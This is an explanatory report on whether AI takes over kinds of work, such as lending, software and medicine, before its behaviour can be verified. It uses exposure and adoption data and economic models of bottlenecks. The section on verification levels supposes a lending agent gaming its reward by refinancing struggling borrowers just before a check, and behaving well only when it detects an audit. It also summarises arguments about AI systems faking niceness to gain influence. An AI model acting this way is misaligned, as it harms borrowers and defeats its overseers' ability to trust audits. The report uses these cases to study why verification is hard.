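# Does AI Automate Work in the Order in Which Its Alignment Can Be Verified?

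## What does it mean for the two orders to match?

Artificial intelligence (AI) takes over some kinds of work years before others, and some kinds are far easier to check. A programmer can test a short piece of code in seconds, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound. Kinds of work can therefore be put in two orders: by when AI systems begin to do them, and by when people become able to verify that those systems behave as intended. If AI systems take over high-stakes work well before anyone can verify their behavior, serious failures could build up unnoticed.

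Whether the two orders match is a question for both labour economics, which studies what work machines take over, and AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. A loan officer's job can illustrate the terms of both fields.

### One job and its tasks

A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a loan file, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Loan Officers*, an entry in O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists 30 tasks for a job that about 301,400 Americans held in 2024. Loan officers compute payment schedules and check bills. They also analyse applicants' finances, approve loans up to a set limit, handle complaints and negotiate with borrowers who have fallen behind. AI could compute the schedules perfectly and be useless in the negotiations, so it makes more sense to date the automation of each task than of the whole job.

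Exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. Under one definition, described by The Decoder, researchers count a task as directly exposed if a language model, or software built on one, can cut the time it takes by 50%. They conceded that the threshold was "somewhat arbitrary", and their measure does not separate helping a worker from replacing one. A high score for loan officers would mean that AI could save them a lot of time, but not necessarily that the bank could do without them.

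Adoption is the measured use of AI for a task by the people or firms that do it, and it can fall far short of exposure. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found that AI could in theory cover most tasks in business and finance, among other fields, but that actual use in most sectors was only a fraction of that (reported in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, calls the two quantities theoretical and observed exposure. The observed figure counts tasks that people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so it would not include a credit model that a bank built for itself. Even so, the order in which AI takes over work has to come from evidence of use, because exposure is at best a forecast of use.

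AI use can be automation, where AI does a task in a person's place, or augmentation, where it helps a person do the task. In the March edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with Claude into five types (directive, feedback loop, task iteration, validation and learning) and groups these under the two headings. The balance depends heavily on the setting. In an earlier edition, Anthropic found augmentation in just over half of conversations on its consumer website, while automation dominated the traffic from software that calls Claude directly.

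Lending has examples of both. Upstart, an American company whose AI models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, describes over 90% of its loans as fully automated, with no human intervention on its own side. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reports 91% for the third quarter of 2025. For mortgages, the Canadian bank TD (2026) instead uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of steps with little human help, to support a human underwriter. The agent classifies the applicant's documents, calculates income, looks for discrepancies and writes the underwriter a summary memo. In TD's early results, this took under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours.

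TD has automated the writing of the memo but only augmented the decision, which an underwriter still makes. The agent can still affect that decision, because an underwriter who reads only the summary will miss whatever the agent left out. Oversight means the people, tests and tools that detect and correct a system's bad behaviour. The underwriter is part of it, but how much they can catch depends on what they are shown. TD also has a team that evaluates models for privacy, security, fairness, accountability and explainability before release and monitors them afterwards.

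Alignment is a property of the system itself. An aligned system pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Alignment is different from competence. A credit model that misjudges freelancers' incomes may still be pursuing what the bank wants, while a lending agent could predict repayment very accurately and use that ability for something the bank never wanted.

### Four levels of verification

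People who say they have "verified" an AI system may mean any of four levels of verification, and a system can pass one level and fail the next.

The first level is an output check, in which someone can easily compare a single result with the right answer. This works for a payment schedule and for the income figure in a mortgage memo, which a clerk can recompute from the payslips. But a memo can have every sum right and still recommend the wrong decision, and no document in the file shows whether the applicant will repay.

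That requires the second level, reliability measurement, which means knowing the usual error rate from representative work. This can be hard even with plenty of data, because a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in bail decisions, where a court never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Let Y be the true outcome, μ(X) the model's prediction from the application X, and Z = 1 for an approved applicant. The bank wants the average squared error over everyone who applies, E[(Y − μ(X))²], but it can compute only the average over those it approved, E[(Y − μ(X))² | Z = 1].

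In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for loans and the model approves 600, of whom 30 default. The bank sees an error rate of 5%. Suppose also that 300 of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. The model was then wrong about 330 people in 1,000, or 33%, but the bank's records show only the 30 defaults. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated the accuracy and fairness of lending algorithms for the full population.

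Lenders have a workaround called reject inference. As *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains, it fills in the missing outcomes by methods such as reweighting or extrapolating from observed cases. This replaces missing data with an assumption about how refused applicants resemble accepted ones. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) has the same difficulty. It predicts the hidden outcomes with a model, and warns that these predictions will misclassify some people and can amplify existing biases. A lender could get real data by approving some applicants at random, if it were willing to bear the losses.

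Another obstacle is feedback delay, the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work was right. For loans, it runs to years. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, lists five quarters' worth of personal loans that, as of 30 June 2026, the company expected to fall short of the returns targeted when the loans were made. The oldest were from the second quarter of 2023, and three years later Upstart was still forecasting their returns. A shortfall may also reflect the economy more than the model, which makes it harder to tell whether the model was wrong.

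The third level is a rare-failure bound, which requires enough field evidence to put an upper limit on the rate of severe failures. An average error rate gives little information about that limit. If a system handles n independent cases without a severe failure, the highest failure rate p still compatible with that record at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. To show that severe failures occur in fewer than one case in 100,000, a lender would need about 300,000 independent cases without one. Loans are not independent in a recession, because it affects all borrowers together. For this purpose, a lender that has made a million loans but seen only one recession has closer to one observation than a million. Its model could have a well-measured error rate in ordinary years and still approve a ruinous batch of loans just before a downturn.

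Alignment evidence, the fourth level, means good grounds to expect intended behaviour in new conditions, when nobody is observing, or when deception would benefit the system. More field data of the same kind may not supply it. For example, a lending agent that earns reward whenever a loan is still in good standing after twelve months might discover that it can refinance struggling borrowers in month eleven. Its arithmetic is correct, its measured default rate is low, and it handles several hundred thousand loans without a recorded disaster. If the agent can also tell an auditor's test files from real ones, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave impeccably in the audit as well. The fourth level matters for systems that can plan and can model the people checking them, and hardly matters for a conventional scoring formula, which can do neither.

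Not every task needs all four levels. An output check is enough for a payment schedule. Routine decisions on small loans need a measured error rate. They also need some bound on severe failures, since one model may decide very many of them. An agent with authority over a bank's whole loan book would need the fourth level too.

### Where the worry comes from

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is a well-known statement of the idea that AI will advance faster in whatever people can measure. Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published it as an online post and wrote that none of its concerns were new. The first half contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, with the goals people actually have, such as preventing crime. Trial and error works well on the first kind, and machine learning makes it much more powerful, so the gap between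 the two widens. For a while, people notice and fix the bad proxies. Eventually the fixes become too complex for unaided human reasoning and themselves require trial and error, aimed at another measurable target. Christiano thought there might be no single point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The second half explains why the fourth level of verification is a separate problem. Training keeps whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own ends would score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. If developers reward systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes its best strategy. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce systems like this. One reason for comfort in the post is that developers modify successful systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough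 to fake them.

*What failure looks like* does not rank kinds of work or date their automation, but its first half supports both a match and a mismatch between the two orders. If AI advances fastest where results are measurable, it advances fastest where output checks exist, so the two orders should roughly agree at the first level. They would diverge at higher levels, where a system can score well without behaving well.

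The worry about timing adds some economics. Set out in full, it has five premises.

1. Economic pressure decides what AI automates. Firms use it where it saves or earns the most. The main rival view is that AI first takes over what it can most easily learn, which may be the work that is easiest to check, since reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries a task many times and gets a reward for attempts that score well) needs something to do the scoring. The relevant questions are "Which work is AI taking over first?", on exposure rankings and measured use, and "Does AI learn easily checked work first?"
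2. That pressure favours bottleneck tasks, which limit total output because other tasks cannot make up for a shortage of them. If ten clerks can prepare files faster than one underwriter can decide on them, the decision is the bottleneck. "Are bottleneck tasks automated first or last?" tests this.
3. Some of these bottlenecks are high-stakes. This has to be settled field by field, in the questions on software and office work, on AI research, on medicine, law, finance and government, and on vehicles, power plants and weapons.
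4. Verification for high-stakes work matures later than the automation of it. The same field-by-field questions supply the dates, and "How well can anyone verify that a system is aligned?" deals with the fourth level, which is common to all of them.
5. Firms deploy anyway. "Do companies wait for checks before they deploy?" tests this, partly through an economic model in which the cost of verification limits what firms hand over.

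The argument needs all five. The last matters a lot, because if firms wait for adequate checks, slow verification delays automation and no dangerous gap opens. Lending offers slight evidence both ways. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. TD says it puts its models through a series of checks before using them.

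### Why order alone settles little

If the premises were all in doubt, someone could still compare the two orders directly, but even a perfect match would be weak reassurance. The example below uses four tasks that AI takes over in successive years and two imaginary histories of verification.

| Task | AI takes it over | Verifiable in history A | Lag in A | Verifiable in history B | Lag in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
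| Payment schedules | 2025 | 2029 | 4 years | 2024 | −1 year |
| Loan memos | 2026 | 2030 | 4 years | 2023 | −3 years |
| Small-loan approvals | 2027 | 2031 | 4 years | 2022 | −5 years |
| Credit policy | 2028 | 2032 | 4 years | 2021 | −7 years |

In history A the orders match exactly, with a rank correlation of +1, but every task runs unverified for four years. No task runs unverified in history B, where the orders are exact opposites and the correlation is −1. A researcher who judged safety by the correlation alone would wrongly conclude that history A is safer.

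The more useful quantity is the verification lag, which is the time from when AI takes over a task to when the level of verification its stakes require becomes available. If AI takes over task i in year Aᵢ and that level becomes available in year Vᵢ, the lag is Vᵢ − Aᵢ. A negative lag means that verification came first.

Lags should also be weighted, because a year without verification can do far more harm in some tasks than in others. Suppose reminder letters have a stake of 1 and credit approvals a stake of 100. If the letters run unverified for six years and the approvals for one, the weighted total is 6 + 100 = 106. If the lags are swapped, the total is 1 + 600 = 601, although the average lag is still three and a half years. In general, the weighted total is Σ sᵢ × max(0, Vᵢ − Aᵢ), where sᵢ is the harm that a year of undetected failure in task i could do. The maximum prevents surplus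 checking in one task from offsetting missing checks in another, since ten years of sound tests on billing do not help an applicant whom a credit model wrongly refuses.

Nobody can assign a precise value to sᵢ, but it should rise with the size of the possible harm, the difficulty of undoing it, and the number of decisions that could go wrong together. The last factor is easy to overlook when lenders share a supplier. A careless loan officer harms the customers of one branch, while an error in a model like Upstart's could affect the customers of more than 100 lenders at once.

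The dates are also uncertain. Adoption spreads gradually, so Aᵢ depends on whether one counts from when the first bank uses a system or from when most banks do. Vᵢ can be pushed back, since a new version of a model may invalidate evidence that took years to collect about the old one. Where verification has not reached the required level by December 2026, the lag is still growing, so the time elapsed so far is only its minimum.

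## Which work is AI taking over first?

Most rankings of jobs by their exposure to AI derive from the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). For that paper, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock collected ratings of whether AI could save 50% of the time needed for each task that O*NET lists for an occupation. People who knew the models well provided one set of ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-4 provided another. A task is directly exposed if the model alone could save that much time, and indirectly exposed if someone would first have to build software around the model.

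A job's score depends on how much the indirectly exposed tasks count, and Eloundou and colleagues offer three versions. If d is the share of a job's tasks with direct exposure and s the share with only indirect exposure, the three scores are:

- α = d
- β = d + 0.5s
- ζ = d + s

Suppose that 6 of a loan officer's 30 tasks are directly exposed and 15 indirectly (the counts are invented). With the same job and the same technology, exposure is 20% by α, which counts only the direct tasks, 45% by β, which also counts each indirect task as half, and 70% by ζ, which counts both kinds in full.

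The ratings also don't measure whether anyone may use AI for a task. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) try to separate what AI can do from what it is allowed to do. They had three language models grade 23,850 pieces of work from O*NET on the reasoning each requires, the physical contact it involves and the rules that restrict AI in it. By their estimate, 40.2% of US labour time goes to work that AI can reason about, that happens entirely on a computer, and that no professional or legal rule protects. Professional standards, statutes and the demand for a morally responsible human hold back a further 19.6%. Licensing tends to cover work where mistakes do serious harm, so a good part of that 19.6% is probably high-stakes work that AI could speed up before the rules allow it.

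### From possible use to observed use

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory calculated Anthropic's measure of observed exposure by combining Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with records of what people do with Claude. They kept the tasks that were rated as feasible and showed enough work-related use. They gave full weight to fully automated use and half weight to use that only assists a person. They then averaged over the tasks in each job, weighting each task by the time it takes.

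Computer programmers have the highest exposure score, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Financial analysts are also among the most exposed. Thirty percent of workers score zero because their tasks hardly ever appear in Claude's traffic. They include cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers.

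A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, no matter how many programmers still do it by hand, so the programmers' 75% does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of American programming. The score also gives more weight to automated use than to assistance, so a job in which Claude assisted with every task and automated none would score only 50%. Even if Claude covers every task in a job, about half of the use must be automated on average for the job to reach 75%.

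Across computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure is 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest several reasons for gaps like this, including legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to verify the result. One of their examples is authorising drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing. The reverse is rare, since Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible 97% of the tasks that did appear in Claude's traffic.

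How much people hand over varies with the product as well as the task. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that computing tasks made up about a third of conversations on Claude's consumer website in November 2025 and nearly half of the traffic from other companies' software. Office and administrative tasks had risen three percentage points since August, to 13% of the software traffic. Since most of that traffic is automated, Appel and colleagues take the rise as a sign that businesses are automating back-office routines such as email, scheduling and document processing. By mid-2026, Anthropic had also found that a typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat and office products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent.

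These records bear on the worry's first premise, that economic pressure decides what AI automates. Anthropic reports that workers in the top quarter of observed exposure earn 47% more on average than those with none. We would expect this gap if AI went where labour is expensive, but also if it went wherever work is done on a screen. Exposed jobs such as customer service and data entry are not the best-paid screen work. The rival view is that AI goes first where it learns most easily. The Reinforcement Learning Feasibility Index, which ranks work on that basis, is covered in "Does AI learn easily checked work first?"

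### The official categories

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own classification in August 2026, alongside its job projections for 2025 to 2035. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* lists five outside sources for the classification. Three estimate what AI could do: the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, similar ratings by the model GPT-3.5 Turbo, and an older survey that related ten uses of AI to the abilities each job requires. The other two record how AI is used: observed exposure and a Microsoft study of conversations with its assistant, Copilot.

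The Microsoft study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes what the user is trying to do from what the AI does. When someone asks Copilot how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while Copilot does the work of a trainer. The distinction helps separate work that people may delegate to AI from work they do with its help.

To combine the sources, BLS converted each score to a percentile rank. It took the median rank of the three estimates and the median of the two records of use, then used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high categories. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, were rated very high. BLS projects that employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4% and that employment of customer service representatives will shrink by 5%, though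 both occupations are rated very high. The agency warns that its categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation and are not forecasts of adoption or job losses.

Percentile ranks show only how a job compares with other jobs. If AI became twice as useful for every job, no category would change. The five sources are also less independent than they look. The GPT-3.5 exercise applied the framework of Eloundou and colleagues, and observed exposure counts only tasks that they rated as feasible, so three of the five rely on the same ideas about what a language model can do. All three estimates assume the AI of mid-2023 or earlier.

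Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a comparison by Gimbel and colleagues, who found that seven measures of AI exposure agreed least about the most exposed occupations, where agreement would be most useful. The rankings are good evidence that AI reaches programmers before cooks, but much poorer evidence on whether it reaches programmers before customer service staff.

### What workers report

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers aged 18 to 64 in four waves of a national online survey between August 2025 and May 2026. O*NET has about 2,000 detailed work activities, too many for a questionnaire, so the researchers first identified each person's occupation and then showed only its ten most important activities. Respondents ticked the ones they did, and those who used generative AI at work then ticked the ones it regularly helped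 with. The adoption rate for a task is the share of the people doing it who use AI for it.

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across the four survey waves combined, the share was 87.3% for computer and information research scientists, 85.4% for information security analysts and 81.2% for programmers. It was just under 80% for both personal financial advisers and chief executives. Animal caretakers (5.3%), receptionists (7.6%) and practical nurses (10.4%) had the lowest shares.

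The tasks with the highest rates of AI use were reading documents to gather technical information (61.3%) and preparing research reports (60.7%). Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks, collect specimens from patients or assist with medical procedures. These zeros are uncertain because the researchers included tasks with as few as 20 responses. If none of 20 respondents report using AI for a task, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, according to the formula for rare failures in the previous section.

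Bick and colleagues call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% of tasks have rates above 50%, and none exceed 70%. If AI takes over a task only once most of the people who do it use AI for it, very few tasks had met that condition by May 2026, and many of those people were using AI to help with the work rather than handing it over.

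The survey also lets us test the exposure scores. If a score is useful here, the occupations it ranks high should have high adoption. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption across occupations each score explains.

| Exposure score | Variation in adoption explained |
|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues (2021), from abilities | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 50% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 40% |
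| Webb (2020), from patents | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018), for earlier machine learning | under 1% |

Across tasks, the three versions of the exposure measure from Eloundou and colleagues explain between 7% and 44% of the variation in AI adoption. The α version counts only what a language model could speed up without added tools, and its weak fit suggests that people adopt AI largely where someone has built tools around the model.

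Even the best score predicts little about an individual's use of AI. A worker's exact occupation explains under 18% of the variation in whether that person uses AI at all. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and the task and the individual worker together explain 44%. Age, education, sex and race add very little. Bick and colleagues point to experience, since people who had already used AI for six months applied it to more of their tasks, though keener people may also have started earlier.

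AI use falls furthest below the level predicted from ζ in clerical and medical work. The predicted rate for medical secretaries is 61%, but only 16.8% use AI. For prescribing treatments, the predicted rate is 25.5% and the actual rate is 4.9%. For evaluating patients, the rates are 17.9% and 4.2%. Bick and colleagues suggest that liability, privacy rules and regulation may limit use where work involves care or safety. They inferred this from the kinds of task with the largest shortfalls and did not ask workers for their reasons.

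Checking documents for accuracy or compliance is also on that list, with adoption at 7.9% against a predicted 27.6%. Workers in the survey use AI far more to prepare reports than to check documents. If that holds more generally, AI is adding work that needs checking faster than it is helping people check it.

AI adoption exceeds the predictions in jobs where people decide for themselves how to work. It is 50.1% in legal research, against a predicted 27.8%, and 70.9% among special education teachers, against a predicted 38.6%. This is a problem for any simple version of the economic premise, because these workers can start using AI long before an employer has calculated what it would save.

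### Why logs and surveys disagree

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with chat logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. For each source, they calculated what share of all AI use went to each of 332 kinds of task. No two sources' shares correlated above 0.4, and Anthropic's and Microsoft's correlated at only 0.08.

Ranking tasks by chat volume can give a different order from ranking them by adoption, partly because chat volume also depends on how common a task is. The number of chats about a task is ω × a × n, where ω is the task's share of all work, a is its adoption rate and n is the number of chats that one instance takes. Suppose ten times as many people write customer emails as review loan files, half of each group uses AI, and each job takes one chat. Emails would then rank far ahead, with ten times as many chats, even though adoption is the same.

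Chats can also be misclassified, because the software that sorts them usually has the text but not the user's occupation. A professor who asks for help with data is researching a topic, in O*NET's terms, but the software may label the chat as data analysis, which O*NET does not list for that job. Such errors inflate broad categories. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats are classified as editing written materials, an activity that O*NET lists for occupations employing only 2.4% of workers. In each comparison between the survey and a company's logs, a single kind of task accounts for at least half of the squared disagreement.

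The low correlations understate how well the sources agree on the order of tasks, because a few very large categories can strongly affect an ordinary correlation. Rank correlations, which use only the order, are 0.62 to 0.69 between pairs of chat logs and 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and the logs. The companies' records therefore agree fairly well with each other on the order of tasks, and less well with what workers report.

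Part of the remaining disagreement is about automation, so it matters a great deal here. The table shows observed exposure and the survey results for the three most exposed jobs. The columns measure different things, so only the pattern down each column can be compared.

| Occupation | Observed exposure of the job's tasks | Workers who say they use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 81.2% |
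| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 26.7% |

Programmers rank high in both the survey and the logs. Customer service and data entry rank near the top in the logs but well down in the survey. The survey may be right, since the logs may include many chats that resemble customer service but come from people in other jobs. But a survey of workers is poorly suited to detecting full automation. When a company's software sends a customer's question straight to Claude, no employee uses AI to answer it, and a representative who handles only the remaining calls can truthfully report not using AI. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because respondents may not notice AI built into other software.

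Payroll records give some support to the view that AI is automating work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other work. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks more than it assists with them. However, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers of all ages, so any replacement on this scale was still confined to entry-level hiring.

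### Ability on paid work

Adoption figures also go out of date quickly, because AI is improving faster than surveys can track its use. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

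When an agent fails on most projects, someone still has to tell the good results from the bad. But the success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, so the last wave of the adoption survey, in May 2026, already reflects an earlier stage of the technology. The ranking of occupations by adoption may last longer than the rates themselves. Adoption rates by occupation had correlations of about 0.8 between waves of that survey, so occupations mostly kept their places while overall use grew.

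According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI systems in 2025 matched or outperformed up to 47% of industry professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's test of a fixed set of economically valuable tasks. That was well above the 2.5% on freelance projects at about the same time. AI systems can evidently do well on defined assignments long before they can deliver whole projects. Neither overall score shows which field AI is taking over first.

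People who use AI heavily also think it can do more than appears in the logs. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026 and asked what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were systematically higher than the observed exposure of their occupations, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year. The respondents were far from typical, since about 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of US employees. But those in occupations with higher observed exposure tended to give higher answers, which is some evidence that the measure ranks occupations in roughly the right order.

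### A ranking of broad fields

The evidence supports the rough order below for civilian work in the United States up to late 2026. The order gives more weight to automation than to assistance because the question is what AI takes over.

| Place | Field | Main evidence | Agreement between sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software | 75% observed exposure; 81% of programmers use AI | Strong |
| 2 | AI research | 87% of computing research scientists use AI | Few sources, and the occupation is broader than AI |
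| 3 | Office and customer service work | 67–70% observed exposure in the leading jobs | Poor: 27–30% of workers in the same jobs report using AI |
| 4 | Finance | About 80% of personal financial advisers use AI | Mixed: 18% of bank tellers do |
| 5 | Law | 50% adoption for legal research | Mixed: use in research, none in court |
| 6 | Medicine | 5% adoption for prescribing; 10% of practical nurses use AI | Fair on low use, but exposure scores predict much more |
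| 7 | Transport and infrastructure | No reported use of AI to drive trucks | Poor: the measures miss self-driving vehicles |
| – | Defence | None of these measures covers it | – |

AI research could arguably come first. AI researchers report the highest AI adoption of any occupation. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its own AI research and development in August 2026, a figure that "Can AI research be automated before alignment research can be checked?" examines. Software ranks above AI research here because the evidence for software comes from many employers. AI research's high rank matters to the argument because it is the clearest case of high-stakes work near the top of the list. Medicine, where errors can be just as hard to undo, comes much later.

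Finance and office work would swap places in the ranking if assistance counted as much as automation. Both measures also miss credit models like Upstart's, which may have automated a bank's lending decisions years before its staff began using a chatbot.

Legal work shows a similar split. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS expects AI's effects on employment to be concentrated in a few areas, including legal services, computing, the arts and media, and business administration. AI adoption in legal research is already well above the predicted level, while Massenkoff and McCrory cite representing clients in court as an example of work AI cannot do. An error in the research can still reach court if the lawyer presenting it has not checked it.

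In transport, the gap in coverage is large enough to make the ranking doubtful. Bick and colleagues found that 55.9% of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs say they use generative AI at work. The researchers suggest they may use it for directions, but none of this use involves AI driving the vehicle. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga reported in March 2026 that Waymo, a robotaxi company, was providing more than 450,000 paid rides a week in over 15 cities. AI does all the driving on those rides, but surveys of drivers and chat logs would not record any of them.

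In infrastructure, too, people can use AI in a job without using it for the central task. Among industrial electrical and electronics repairers, 73.2% use AI for some part of their work, but nobody in the survey reported using it to inspect electrical systems for defects. Defence can't be placed in the order because Bick and colleagues surveyed only civilians, and records of office chatbots would not show what a weapon does. The dates for defence have to come from deployment records, which are covered in "How far have checks come in vehicles, power plants and weapons?"

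## Are bottleneck tasks automated first or last?

Exposure rankings average over a job's tasks, as if each task contributed separately. This is misleading when one slow task can hold up all the others. The worry about timing partly assumes that economic pressure will lead AI to automate these bottleneck tasks early. Economic models support only part of this assumption. Automating a bottleneck pays very well, but a task is often a bottleneck because machines do it badly.

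### Weak links

The models go back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's theory, the quality of the final product depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. If a loan application goes through five steps and staff get each one right 95% of the time, the whole application comes out right 77% of the time. Perfecting four of the steps raises that to 95%. But if staff get the fifth step right only half the time, the whole application can't come out right more than 50% of the time, however much the other four improve.

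Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a softer version of this idea to the whole economy. Leaving out the weights on individual tasks, their production function is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i and Y is total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is a weak link, and even an infinite amount of all the other tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. One of their reasons is that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite enormous growth in computing power. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

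Suppose that software requires two tasks, writing code and reviewing it. With σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1/code + 1/review).

| Code | Review | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.00 |

Increasing code tenfold less than doubles output, to 0.91, and another tenfold increase adds only 9%. Increasing review tenfold instead of code the second time would raise output from 0.91 to 5. Once writing code takes little effort, nearly all the remaining gain comes from automating review. With code at 10 and review at 1, a small increase in review adds 100 times as much output as an equal increase in code.

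In the top row, however, review is no more of a bottleneck than writing, because both enter the formula in the same way. Review becomes the bottleneck only once AI automates writing, so in this example the bottleneck comes second by construction.

### When a firm automates a task

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either machines or people can do any task. Capital K and labour L each have their own productivity ψ in task i, so that Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ. If a unit of capital costs r and a unit of labour costs w, a firm automates the task when

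ψₖᵢ/r ≥ ψₗᵢ/w

A firm automates a task only if a dollar spent on machines gets at least as much of the task done as a dollar spent on wages. A reviewer who earns $100 an hour and checks four code changes an hour costs $25 a change. If AI can do an equally good check for $5, it replaces the reviewer. If an equally good check costs $40 because someone has to correct the AI's mistakes, the reviewer stays, however much code is waiting. This condition compares the costs of two ways of doing one task and leaves out the benefit to the rest of the firm, so a shortage of reviewers affects the choice only if it raises their pay. If their pay doubled, a human check would cost $50, and the firm would switch to the $40 AI check.

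Jones and Tonetti also make an assumption closer to the premise, that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task that people still do. In their model, more labour goes to the tasks people do slowly, so the tasks that use the most labour are also the ones that hold back output. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as chess or complex mathematics, tends to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines. They need the assumption to estimate past automation and leave testing it to future research, so it is not evidence that bottleneck tasks are automated first.

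Moravec's paradox also implies that some bottleneck tasks are automated last. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines stay with people longest, and they increasingly limit output as everything else becomes cheap. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal.

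Automating additional tasks has produced large gains in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while their machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure is 57%. Both numbers depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how much work machines did in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti don't report what the figures would be if the true rate of automation were half as high.

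Making machines infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks raises output surprisingly little. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5. Cognitive labour receives roughly a third of output, and making it infinitely productive would add less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3.

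In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth, automating the last weak links also brings an enormous reward. If AI continues the historical pattern of US private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that faster case, income becomes mathematically infinite around 2060, but only if machines take over every essential task.

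*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the very long run. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work and that computing power grows without limit, and he proves that the economy then automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. If only people did one bottleneck task, the machine-made inputs would keep growing while that task's output did not, and moving some computing power to it would eventually be worthwhile. The proof doesn't show when tasks are automated or in what order.

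Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include energy, infrastructure, science, decision-making, logistics and national security. Most of these fields are high-stakes, which supports the premise that some bottlenecks are too. His examples of supplementary work include customer support, which is among the first kinds of work AI is automating. If Restrepo's classification is right, AI has not been automating bottleneck work first, though he offers the examples only as illustrations.

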